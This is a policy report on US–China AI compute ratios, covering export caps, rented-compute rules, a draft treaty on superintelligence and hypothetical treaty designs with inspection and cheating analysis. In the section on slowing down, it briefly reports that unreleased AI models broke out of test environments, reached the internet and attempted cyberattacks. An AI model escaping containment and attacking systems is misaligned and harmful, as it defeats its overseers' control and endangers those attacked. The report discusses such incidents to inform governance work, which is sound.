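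The cap sets a ratio of 2 to 1 for new purchases of one type of chip. American companies also buy newer chips that China is not allowed to buy, so the ratio for all purchases is much higher. CNAS calculated that the rule would let China acquire almost 900,000 H200-equivalents, more than twice what its own factories were likely to make that year. Phillips-Robins and Tan thought the figure could reach 2 million. An H200 does about as much arithmetic as an H100, so 900,000 of them would have increased the compute inside China by about half, from 1.8 million H100-equivalents to 2.7 million. On the rough figures above, and ignoring new American purchases, the ratio of American to Chinese compute would have fallen from 8 to 1 to a little over 5 to 1.

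Critics wanted a ratio that protected more of the lead. John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee on competition with China, proposed allowing sales only while total American AI compute was at least ten times China's. Phillips-Robins and Tan suggested a target of 8 or 9 to 1, which would let some exports continue. Either rule would need a reliable estimate of China's total. For 2025, the American government estimated that Huawei could make 200,000 AI chips, while the research firm SemiAnalysis estimated about 800,000. If rented chips count, ChinaTalk's range for China and a figure of 14.4 million for the United States give a ratio between 3 to 1 and 8 to 1. Moolenaar's rule would not permit any sales at any ratio in that range.

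### What reached China

Very little of the permitted compute has arrived, and the Chinese government is now the main obstacle. American officials had approved ten Chinese companies as buyers by May 2026. The first deliveries came in August, when Beijing began granting import permission case by case. James reports in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (2026) that each company's American license covered up to about 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the mainland. By November about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong without permission to enter the mainland, according to the Reuters report *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (AsiaOne, 2026). Grunewald estimates that about 40,000 had entered the mainland, less than 5 percent of what CNAS thought the rule allowed.

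Chinese companies want the chips. By the end of October, a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan in mainland China, about three times its price a year earlier. The Chinese government fears depending on a supplier that Washington can cut off, and it wants companies to use Chinese processors for inference. It has reportedly considered allowing imports of fewer than 200,000 H200s for training. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have ordered more than 3 million of a less powerful Nvidia graphics card that American rules allow.

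Beijing's response complicates any bargain over the ratio. If the Chinese government wanted only to narrow the gap as fast as possible, it would have let in all 600,000 chips. It evidently prefers compute it controls to compute a foreign government can interrupt. An American offer to sell more chips would therefore be worth less to China than the number of chips suggests, at least if the offer were easy to revoke.

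The United States then restricted rented compute. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires a license to supply advanced chips to any data center in the world that the supplier knows will provide significant computing power to companies headquartered in China. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", or roughly 760 H100s, since one H100 scores about 15,800. Data centers that already provide Chinese companies with computing power above the threshold have 90 days to obtain a license.

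The same rule added license requirements for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which the American government considers likely routes for diversion. Qualifying American companies are exempt, so they can build in Malaysia more easily than a Malaysian company can. The government issued the rule on the day Trump left for Asia to meet Xi Jinping (Tang, 2026, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*). If the rule ended all such rentals, which is unlikely, China would lose over a third of the compute in ChinaTalk's estimate.

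### A draft treaty with one threshold for all

The most developed proposal for an agreed limit takes a different approach. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, want to stop the development of AI much more capable than humans until developers can build it safely. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that regards such AI as a threat to human survival. Their draft limits what anyone may do with chips:

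- Nobody may train a new model with more than 10^24 FLOP.
- Training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP need approval and monitoring.
- Smaller runs need neither.
- Nobody may keep more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside a monitored site.

The last limit supports the others. In a well-run training job using low-precision arithmetic, an H100 can perform roughly 10^15 operations a second, so 16 of them would take about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and about two years to reach 10^24. Someone with 16 chips, which cost around $500,000 in 2025, could therefore do small experiments without inspectors but could not break the ban quickly.

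The numbers reverse for large sites. On paper, Horinger could perform 10^24 operations in under four hours and Colossus 2 in about fifteen minutes. No real training run would divide so neatly among a million chips, but both countries have far more compute than the largest permitted run needs, so the American advantage in chips would help little in training any one new model. It would still matter for inference, because a country with more chips can run more copies of its AI systems and serve more customers.

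All these rules are formally equal between the United States and China, as are the draft's restrictions on research that could lead to superintelligence by making training more efficient. The inequality is between those two countries and everyone else. An Executive Council would govern the agreement. Its first members would be the United States and China, and it could admit other powerful states later. Scher and colleagues say this reflects geopolitical realities and that a small council can change the rules faster. The coalition would control exports of chips and chipmaking equipment, put pressure on countries that stayed out, and disrupt dangerous projects if necessary.

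This resembles the two classes of states in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, except that the privileged states would accept the same limits on training as the others. The council might be the most attractive part of the draft for China, because China would write the rules with the United States. In 1963, by contrast, three other powers presented China with a finished test ban.

Scher and colleagues say one drawback of their plan is that it "cedes the U.S. technological lead in AI". They accept this because they think a race to superintelligence would be worse for everyone, and because a pause by the United States alone might gain only about six months before a Chinese company caught up. Their description is accurate if the lead means the ability to keep moving ahead, since a country that could otherwise train much larger models would have to stop at the same threshold as its rival.

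But the draft bans new training and lets people keep using existing AI. Developers had already passed the threshold when the draft was written. Scher and colleagues estimate that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10^24. If American companies have the best models when the ban begins, they could keep them, and nobody could lawfully train a replacement on the same scale. A Chinese negotiator could object, as Zhou Enlai did to the test ban, that the leading powers had already gathered what they needed. The draft would take away America's future lead but might preserve its present one while the ban lasted. It would also give both countries a reason to finish their largest training runs before the ban started.

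### The argument over slowing down

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for the AI industry to slow down, and the leaders of OpenAI and xAI made similar calls. Unreleased models had recently broken out of test environments, reached the internet and attempted cyberattacks. Amodei also asked the American government for a narrow exemption from antitrust law so that companies could discuss safety. The Associated Press reported that within days chatbot subscribers sued four AI companies, alleging that their leaders' support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors.

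A slowdown among American companies alone would help China catch up, so the discussion soon turned to a joint slowdown. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue that China will not accept a deal on the pace of AI that "puts them permanently in second place". They conclude that the United States must be ready to threaten to throttle China to get a mutual agreement. Tighter controls on chips and rented compute would be one way to throttle China.

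Whether a slowdown makes second place permanent depends on its form. Suppose that American developers are six months ahead and both countries agree to progress at half their former speed. The difference in capability stays the same, but China now needs a year to reach the current American level. If both countries instead stop at a fixed level of capability, the Americans reach it first and wait while the Chinese catch up. Both rules treat the parties equally, but a Chinese government with no objection to limits as such could still reject the first because it preserves the American lead in capability.

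Goldstein and Salib are predicting the response of a government that nobody has yet offered such a deal. Japan's refusal in 1934 and India's in 1968 give the prediction some support, but Japan had accepted a lower ratio in 1922 to avoid an arms race it expected to lose. Epoch AI found that China's share of the world's AI compute had been shrinking, whereas its share of nuclear warheads has grown. If the Chinese government believes that estimate, it has little reason to expect that waiting will improve its bargaining position. If it expects Huawei to catch up, as the company plans to, it has more reason to hold out for better terms.

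The threat of throttling has a similar weakness. It gives China a reason to accept a deal by making the alternative worse, but it also makes accepting look like giving in to pressure. Americans in the Arctic survey experiment reacted badly to such threats, and the Chinese public might too.

Many American politicians object to a binding limit because they doubt that China would keep it. In a New York Times interview in May 2025, Vice President JD Vance asked what would happen if the United States paused and China did not. That September, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected attempts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI". Both men spoke before the incidents of 2026. Congress is still mostly pushing for tougher controls. The House has passed a bill to extend export controls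 to remote access, and senators have proposed letting Congress review licenses for chip sales to China.

The objection that China would cheat is strongest against a slowdown that relies on promises and weaker against a draft like Scher and colleagues', which would put inspectors where the chips are. Inspections would not satisfy people who believe the United States should stay ahead of China, because they would oppose even a perfectly verified limit if it made the two countries equal.

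### Equal rights and the official dialogue

In October 2023 Xi Jinping announced China's Global AI Governance Initiative, which holds that all countries, whatever their size, strength or social system, should have "equal rights to develop and use AI". The initiative also opposed forming exclusive groups to obstruct other countries' AI development, and using technological monopolies and unilateral coercion to disrupt the supply chain. It did not name the United States, but American export controls had begun the year before. In July 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted by consensus a Chinese resolution on helping developing countries build AI capabilities, so the theme has support well beyond China.

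The principle refers to equal rights but does not mention equal amounts of compute. It clearly rules out a tier system or a published ratio like Moolenaar's. It seems compatible with a training threshold that applies to everyone, or with an equal ceiling on chips, even one that China could not reach for years. A freeze at present levels is harder to classify. The wording could be identical for both countries, as it would be in a fissile material cut-off, but China could argue that a right to develop AI means little without permission to add chips. The principle's wording leaves Chinese negotiators room to accept or reject most designs.

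The American government has no comparable principle for dividing compute. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes the United States as the global leader in advanced computing and promises to promote American technology abroad while keeping sensitive technology from being used against national security. Under that position, China can buy some chips on American terms but has no recognized claim to a share of compute.

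The two governments have nevertheless begun to talk. After Trump and Xi met in September 2026, the United States announced a bilateral dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, Axios reported that month. The leaders discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details. China said in its account that AI should stay "always under human control". US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported that no written statement from the talks included that agreement.

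Human control is an easy subject for unequal powers because it imposes the same duty on both and requires neither to give up chips. Joe Biden and Xi had already affirmed in 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither government has publicly proposed a limit on chips or training runs to the other. The new American restrictions on renting compute to Chinese companies took effect on the day the leaders met in Shenzhen.

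## Which designs could carry over to compute

Neither the United States nor China has proposed a numerical limit on compute, so this example is hypothetical. In it, state A holds 10 million H100-equivalents and state B holds 1 million.

### Four equal rules and a ten-to-one gap

Each rule in the table would read the same for both states, and none would make B give up a chip.

| Rule for both states | A must cut | A may add | B may add | Ratio of A to B |
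|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal ceiling of 10 million | Nothing | Nothing | 9 million | 10:1, falling to 1:1 if B fills the ceiling |
| Equal ceiling of 3 million | 7 million | Nothing | 2 million | 3:1, falling to 1:1 if B fills the ceiling |
| Freeze on new chips | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | 10:1 |
| Equal limit on the size of each training run | Nothing | No limit | No limit | 10:1 at first, then open |

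The limit on training runs looks the most equal, because neither state gives up any chips and neither may use more compute than the other on a single model. But the state with more chips can carry out more of the permitted runs. If a state holds *H* chips that each perform *r* operations a second, and the limit is *L* operations per run, then in *T* seconds it can complete

*HrT*/*L* full-size runs.

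Suppose the limit is 10^27 FLOP, each chip performs 10^15 operations a second, and both countries use all their chips. A could finish a full-size run every 28 hours, or about 315 a year. B would need almost 12 days for each run and could finish about 32 a year. A different limit would change both numbers, but A could still do ten times as many runs as B.

A's extra runs would let it test more ideas, but probably wouldn't make its research ten times as fast. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan 2026), an economic model of a pause in AI development, assumes that quadrupling research compute only doubles the pace of research. On that assumption, ten times the compute would make A's research about 3.2 times as fast. That is still a large advantage, but it would not appear in the treaty.

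A limit on runs is also harder to check than a limit on chips, because inspectors have to find out what the chips are doing. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six ways to do this, from security features inside chips to whistleblower programs, but many of the technologies have yet to be built or stress-tested. A pause in training today would probably mean shutting data centers down, according to David (in Somerville, 2026, *Recent work on AI workload verification*). A state could also split a forbidden run among many small sites. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) gives the example of 20 sites with 5,000 H100s each, where each site would draw about 6 megawatts, or about what 5,500 American homes use. A government could afford this even if the split made the run 30 percent more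 expensive.

The ceiling of 10 million gives B a legal right to catch up, but B may not be able to do so. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* concludes, much as Epoch AI does, that Huawei will fall further behind Nvidia, even on the very generous assumption that Huawei makes 4 million AI chips in 2027. If B were in a similar position, A could accept the ceiling and expect to stay ahead for years. But A would have to stop growing at once, while B could keep building as fast as its factories allowed.

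A ceiling of 3 million chips would require cuts only from A, much as the cuts under the 1990 treaty on forces in Europe fell mainly on the Soviet Union. But the Soviet government was already cutting its army, and a government that is ahead and still building has no comparable reason to switch off 7 million chips.

A freeze is the easiest of the four to verify. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) points out that one company, TSMC, makes almost all advanced processors, three companies make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and one makes the most advanced lithography machines. Inspectors could follow each new chip from the factory, or governments could halt production. But the treaty would have to freeze computing power rather than the number of chips, because otherwise A could replace its old chips with much faster ones that B cannot make.

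The objection to a freeze, which Goldstein and Salib predict China would raise, is that it would make second place permanent. As with a fissile material cut-off, B might still gain if A would otherwise build more than ten times as fast as B.

Equal limits on additions would reduce the 10:1 ratio between A and B. The Continuations blog post *Slowing Down the Race to Superintelligence* proposes that the United States and China limit how many gigawatts of additional data centers they build. Suppose each state were allowed to add 500,000 H100-equivalents a year, and did. After five years A would have 12.5 million and B 3.5 million. The ratio would have fallen to about 3.6:1, but A's lead would still be 9 million. A's government could cite the unchanged lead, and B's could cite the lower ratio.

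### Freedom to mix training, inference and chip types

SALT II could set equal totals because the Soviet Union led in missile launchers and the United States led in bombers. A leads B in the total of all chips, so letting each state choose its own mix would not equalize their totals, though counting in another unit might. *Modeling AI-Driven Production and Competitiveness* (2025) cites a white paper from a Chinese government institute that puts China's share of the world's "intelligent computing capacity" at 39 percent and the United States' at 31 percent. A disagreement that wide over the totals could block an equal ceiling, as it did for NATO and the Warsaw Pact in Vienna.

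Freedom to mix is more useful if the treaty limits only one use of compute. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes this for AI companies. In its example, a company that spends 66 percent of its compute on research to make its models more capable would cut that share to 20 percent and use 51 percent to serve customers.

If A and B both started with 66 percent of their compute in research, a limit of 20 percent would cut A's research compute from 6.6 million H100-equivalents to 2 million and B's from 660,000 to 200,000, leaving the ratio at 10:1. An equal ceiling of 2 million on research compute would require the same cut from A but let B put all 1 million of its chips into research. The research ratio would fall to about 3:1 at once, and to 2:1 if B used all its chips that way. A could use its other 8 million chips to serve customers, so its companies would keep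 most of their income. The ceiling of 3 million on total holdings would instead take 7 million of A's chips out of use.

This is probably the most attractive form of equal ceiling for A, but the boundary between uses would be hard to enforce. Companies increasingly use AI agents to do AI research, and an agent writing training code looks much like one working for a customer. Dean and Larsen think robust auditing could limit the error to about 6 percent. If that meant 6 percent of all compute, A could hide 600,000 H100-equivalents of research, almost as much as B had been using before the treaty, while B could hide only 60,000.

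Physical limits could make the boundary between inference and training firmer. Scher and Thiergart suggest connecting chips in groups of, for example, 128, with fast links inside each group and very slow links to the outside. The slow links would be enough to answer users' questions but not to train a large model across many groups. A state could then reserve some of its sites for inference and prove that it had done so without revealing its code.

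The treaty would also have to give each type of chip a weight. Dean and Larsen's accounts convert Nvidia, Google and Amazon chips into common GPU-hours. Governments would argue over those weights, just as they would over H100-equivalents. Equal weights for training and inference would favor a state whose chips were good at both.

### What A could offer in return

Under a freeze, A could compensate B with chips. If A transferred 1 million of its own H100-equivalents, the ratio would fall from 10:1 to 4.5:1. If A made or bought another million for B, the ratio would fall to 5:1 and A would keep all its own chips. Congress would probably prefer the second method, but many of its members oppose both. When American officials proposed an alert system for AI incidents to China in September 2026, they also kept export controls out of the talks, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *The US has proposed an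 AI incident alert system to China*.

Past bargains that lasted relied on compensation that was hard to revoke. Delivered chips are hard to take back, but compute that A hosts for B is much weaker compensation. If B could use 1 million H100-equivalents in A's data centers, its compute would normally double, but A could cut off the hosted half in a crisis. China's reluctance to let in American chips suggests it would value hosted compute even less.

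Sharing access to AI models might work better. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes proposed devices that would attach to AI chips and enforce agreed rules. A leading state could place a model on other states' devices with no way to withdraw it later, and those states could use it privately. They would then gain some of the benefit of the leading state's chips without gaining the chips. The leading state would have to trust that the others could not copy the model or remove its restrictions.

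The same work describes a mutual veto, under which each bloc could disable much of the other's compute. The rule would be the same for both, but in the example A would put 10 million H100-equivalents at risk and B only 1 million. B would gain leverage to ask A to slow down or share technology. A would accept this only if it trusted the devices completely and feared an unrestrained race more than B's veto. The veto could also fail to protect the weaker bloc if the gap between the two economies kept widening, because the stronger bloc would have other ways to threaten it.

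Energy is less suitable as compensation. China generated more than twice as much electricity as the United States in 2024, according to the Atlantic Council's *Why exporting advanced chips to China endangers US AI leadership*. If B had a similar surplus, it would have no use for A's electricity, though A might want B's. The two could trade by having A's companies build data centers in B, but A's military would surely object because B would gain some physical control over A's chips.

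### Limits that fall mainly on the leader

The 1922 naval treaty and the Iran deal placed the tighter limits on the weaker party. Scher and Thiergart imagine the reverse in one of three hypothetical futures. They call these futures plausible but don't necessarily expect them. In that scenario, an American company working with the US government develops an AI system that can do almost any job a person can do remotely. The United States has about 80 percent of the world's AI chips. China fears that the system will rapidly improve itself and threatens war if American development continues.

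The United States and China reach a "mostly one-directional agreement" to avoid a war. China checks that American AI development is moving slowly. Inspectors watch mainly American sites because China has little compute. China might also receive the previous generation of American models or a direct share of the economic gains.

This agreement would benefit China materially and give it little to be ashamed of, so the difficulty would lie with the United States. In the scenario, the United States signs under threat of nuclear war, and a government that signs under threat will look for a way out once the threat has passed. Whether the exemption for China works also depends on how much compute is dangerous. In the example, B could complete a run of 10^27 FLOP in 12 days with its uninspected chips. If a run that size could produce the system A had agreed not to build, A would be restraining itself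 for nothing.

A could voluntarily open its data centers to inspectors without accepting a one-sided limit, as President Johnson offered to do with American civilian nuclear plants in 1967. Inspections of those plants could catch little, but an equal limit on training runs would bind A as well as B, so inspections of A's sites could reveal real violations. According to Scher and Thiergart, inspectors could immediately begin visiting data centers, counting chips and installing cameras. B could see the inspections work on A before having to admit inspectors itself, although Congress would want a deadline for B to follow.

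A's companies would worry about their trade secrets, and its government would worry about the security of its models. Counting chips and filming doors reveals much less than reading code, so A could begin with those two measures.

A self-declared limit would let each government announce a figure as its own decision. B might say it needed 3 million H100-equivalents for its development plan, and A might say 10 million was enough for its own. A treaty could then take note of both statements, as the 1990 settlement did with Germany's troop limit. The treaty would not have to state a ratio, although anyone could calculate one. The wording would suit China's principle of equal rights to develop AI, but Japan rejected a similar British proposal in 1934 when it wanted a larger fleet. Self-declaration helps only after the two governments have privately found numbers both can accept.

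A pledge by A to reduce its holdings later would be worth little on its own, for the same reasons that Article VI of the Non-Proliferation Treaty has disappointed the states without nuclear weapons. The pledge would be more credible if A promised to stop replacing its chips, because chips wear out and become obsolete. Suppose A has 10 million chips that last five years, and a fifth of them reach that age each year. Without replacements, its stock would fall by 2 million a year and reach 3 million after three and a half years. B could check every year that A was not buying replacements, whereas nobody can check whether a government is sincere about negotiating. The pledge would then amount to a converging timetable with dates and annual figures.

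A pledge to share would have to be just as specific. In *Plan A*, a scenario by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, governments make all AI research public so that dozens of companies around the world can catch up with the leaders. That would be a real and irreversible concession by A. It would also help every other country that wanted to build AI systems, including those outside the agreement.

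### Timetables and end dates

Under a converging timetable, B's limit could double each year while A stood still. After *t* years B would have 2^*t* million H100-equivalents, so it would reach A's 10 million when

*t* = log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 years.

A would not have to stop growing entirely. Parity would take 4.9 years if A were allowed to grow by 25 percent a year, and 8 years if it were allowed 50 percent. In either case, B could tell its public that the inequality had an end date. The Montreal Protocol offers some encouragement, but it gave poorer countries more time to cut, whereas this timetable would give B time to build. B might also need A's chips to keep to the timetable, so A would be supporting its rival's growth while restricting its own.

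Gan's model contains a stronger argument against parity. In it, two countries pause AI development, and each worries that the other will secretly restart. A follower that is six months behind and has much less compute needs 12 months to catch up with a leader that has stopped, partly because it has been learning from the leader and has less to learn as the gap closes. If it had the same compute as the leader, it would need only 4.4 months, so the leader would have much less time to discover the cheating and respond.

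The effect on inspections follows from Gan's illustrative payoffs. A country gets 2.5 if both keep the agreement, 3.2 if it cheats successfully, and 1.0 if the other side catches it in time and restarts too. If *p* is the chance of being caught, cheating stops being worthwhile when

3.2 − 2.2*p* ≤ 2.5, or *p* ≥ 32 percent.

Inspections don't have to be close to perfect, but they have to work before the follower catches up. To have a 32 percent chance of finding a secret program within 12 months, inspections need an average detection rate of 0.032 a month. Equal compute leaves only 4.4 months, which raises the required rate to 0.087. In Gan's example, neither country will pay for a rate above 0.056, because the inspections would then cost more than the agreement was worth, so the pause could not begin. If inspections cost half as much, the pause could begin, but it would fail within a year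 because growing compute would shorten the available time further.

Gan chose the payoffs and costs for illustration, so the dates are not forecasts. The finding that closer holdings leave each side less time to react is more reliable. Even with unequal compute, cooperation lasts only about 19 months in Gan's main example, because the follower's compute keeps growing during the pause and a secret program would move faster the later it began. By the same equations, the window stops shrinking if compute stops growing. This is a good argument for combining a limit on training runs with a freeze or cap on new chips, and against a timetable that lets B double its compute every year.

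Finke examines when such limits should end, using an agreement between China and the NATO countries that would cap training compute. Finke assumes that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. Ending the agreement would usually mean raising the cap in steps, and Finke grades possible conditions for raising it by four tests: whether the condition tracks the real risk, whether the parties can tell when it has been met, whether it preserves their freedom to decide, and whether similar conditions have worked before.

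| Condition for raising the cap | Tracks the risk | Verifiable | Preserves sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Fixed date | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No serious AI incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A joint global AI project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Progress in safety and preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |

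No condition for ending the cap does well on every test. A fixed date is simple, but companies could spend the last year preparing for a burst of development. If the cap ends after a period without incidents, someone who wanted to keep it could cause one on purpose. A condition based on progress in safety is closest to the agreement's purpose, but experts don't yet agree on how to measure that progress.

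Finke therefore recommends a fixed term of five years, during which a new organization would draw up the conditions. The parties would have to accept these conditions. If they could not agree in time, they could extend the cap by two years or let it end. Any party could withdraw because of extraordinary events with four months' notice. The fastest construction of a leading data center has taken about four months, so the parties would have time to respond if a country outside the agreement were catching up.

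A term of this length would make an equal cap on training runs easier to accept, since B would not be agreeing to A's larger holdings forever. But expiry would help A more than B, because the state with the better factories can start building again faster when a freeze ends. Unlike Iran, which could look forward to the end of its limits in the 2015 deal, B would have reason to fear the end of the cap unless it had received chips or time to build in the meantime. B would also have to worry that A would block new conditions to let the cap lapse.

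Events could also determine when a limit starts. *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (Wagman, 2026) proposes that the two governments agree on warning signs, such as AI systems taking over much of AI research, and on what they would slow or pause when the signs appeared. If each state had to stop when its own systems showed these signs, the leader would normally stop first, and the follower could narrow the gap before it had to stop too. The rule would be equal on paper but, unusually, would work against the leader, which would therefore have a reason to hide the signs.

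### Where compute differs from weapons

A fixed amount of compute can do more each year because developers find more efficient methods, whereas better software could not have turned one 35,000-ton battleship into ten. If developers halved the compute needed for a given result every year, then after 3.3 years B could do with its 1 million chips what A does with 10 million today, even under a complete freeze. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) examined how much compute past innovations had needed and concluded that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

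Better AI methods weaken every numerical limit, but they affect the treaty's purpose more than the balance between the parties. If both states learn the new methods, A still has ten times B's effective compute. The parties can also lower the cap at regular reviews, or restrict the research itself, as Scher and colleagues' draft treaty does. The Washington treaty slowed the battleship race for more than a decade even though naval designers kept improving ships. A compute limit may not stay useful for as long. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) argues that once a university's computers can train a dangerous system, no agreement between rivals can be verified, because anyone could hide a few of them. Better methods also make small hidden sites more dangerous, and Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that satellites can reliably find sites of about 10,000 H100-equivalents but may miss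 smaller ones.

A national total can exaggerate A's lead because private companies own most of the chips, whereas navies owned the battleships. A's 10 million chips may be split among ten competing companies, while B's government might put all its chips into one project as large as any of theirs. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* argues that China could close part of the real gap this way, because American compute is divided among many companies.

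But governments have limited private companies by treaty before. Under the Montreal Protocol, each government accepted a national limit on ozone-depleting gases and used its own laws to control the companies that made them. AI companies need licenses, electricity, and chips that come from very few suppliers, so a determined government could probably control them at least as well. A limit on the size of each training run applies no matter who owns the chips, so it largely avoids the question of how a country divides its total.

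The ratio also depends on how the treaty assigns chips located abroad. Suppose 2 million of A's 10 million chips are in other countries, and companies from B rent 500,000 of them.

| Counting rule | A | B | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| By owner | 10 million | 1 million | 10:1 |
| By location | 8 million | 1 million | 8:1 |
| By user | 9.5 million | 1.5 million | 6.3:1 |

The Biden administration's export rule combined two of these methods. It capped host countries but let vetted American cloud companies build outside those caps, as Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025) explains. Under a treaty, A would want to count chips by location, at least if it could still use the ones abroad. B would object that A was moving its chips to friendly countries to get around its limit. Counting by user would reveal B's rentals, which B might prefer to keep secret.

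The SALT negotiators left out whatever the parties could not agree to count. Doing the same with compute would be riskier, because a company can move work to another country in seconds. The countries hosting that work would have to join the system or at least admit inspectors. They would also want something in return, since restrictions on remote use already threaten to create new compliance duties for data centers in Southeast Asia, according to Wang (2026), in *US weighs limits on China's access to chips in overseas data centers*.

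Speed is the hardest difference to deal with. Japan could fall behind in cruisers for several years without losing a war, and the delays in the London treaty depended on that. A lead of a few months in AI might be decisive if the leader could use its systems to improve themselves. Each government would then hesitate to accept even a small disadvantage, and it would have to react to cheating within months rather than years.

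If a short lead can decide so much, a treaty is less safe, but an unlimited race is also more dangerous for both states, including the one that expects to win. A secret advance is also not certain to succeed. In Gan's main example, a follower that cheats from the first day of a three-year pause overtakes the frozen leader, but the leader still reaches the final level of capability first after it restarts. If only the first state to reach that level gains a decisive advantage, the follower's cheating doesn't win it one. Nobody knows whether a temporary lead would be decisive, so a treaty should probably assume that it would and include inspections that work within months.

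### A ranking of the designs

The judgments in this table are this report's own, based on the historical record and the arithmetic above. No study cited here has ranked the designs this way.

| Judgment | Design | What the text would state | Main objection | What inspectors must measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promising | Equal limit on training runs, for about five years | The same maximum run for both | B: A can do ten times as many | What large groups of chips are doing |
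| Promising, as a supplement | Voluntary inspection of the leader's sites | A opens its sites first | A's companies: trade secrets | Chips and their locations |
| Conditional | Equal ceiling on research compute | The same research maximum, with other uses free | A: a large cut in research | How each chip's time is divided |
| Conditional | Freeze or equal additions | The same number of new chips | B: A keeps its lead | Factory output and imports |
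| Conditional | Equal ceiling at the leader's level | The same total for both | A: only B can grow | Every chip, by agreed weights |
| Conditional | Chip access or shared models | B receives listed benefits | A's legislators: aid to a rival | Deliveries and use |
| Conditional | Self-declared limits | Each state sets its own figure | Both: the figures can change | The same as for the limits declared |
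| Poor | Equal ceiling far below the leader | The same low total for both | A: loses 7 million chips | Every chip, by agreed weights |
| Poor | Timetable to full parity | Different dates, the same final total | A: pays for B to catch up | Yearly growth in both states |
| Poor | Open-ended pledge by the leader | A will reduce or share in time | B: no date or remedy | Nothing definite |
| Poor, except in a crisis | Limits mainly on the leader | A slows and B receives benefits | A: one-sided restraint | A's development, and later B's |

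The limit on training runs comes first because neither state has to destroy chips or accept a lower number. It also suits a government that fears AI itself more than it fears its rival. B would still be behind, but it would face the same rule as A and could hope to narrow the gap with better methods or new factories. The design depends on inspection tools that are not yet proven. Until they are, the two governments could start with inspections of A's largest sites and a cap on new chips, which they could verify at the factories.

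The conditional designs mostly depend on one another. B would find it hard to accept a freeze without chips or models in return, and A is unlikely to supply either without a limit on what B can do with them. An equal ceiling at A's level could work if B's factories remained weak, but selling B chips would undermine A's reason for accepting it. Self-declaration could make any of these limits easier to announce.

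A timetable to full parity might rank higher if inspections became cheap and quick, or if it stopped short of parity, for example at 3:1. Starting from 10:1, B would reach that ratio in about 1.7 years if it doubled its compute annually and A added none. A would still have a substantial lead, but less time to respond to cheating than at 10:1.

The wording matters more if people come to see chips as a mark of national rank, as they once saw battleships. If they don't, B's government could accept a plain freeze with adequate compensation, and negotiators could spend less effort making unequal limits look equal. Chinese officials may also distrust the precedents. In Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China*, an American recalls that when he cited the nuclear talks between Washington and Moscow at a meeting in Beijing, his counterpart replied, "That did not end well for the Soviet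 Union."
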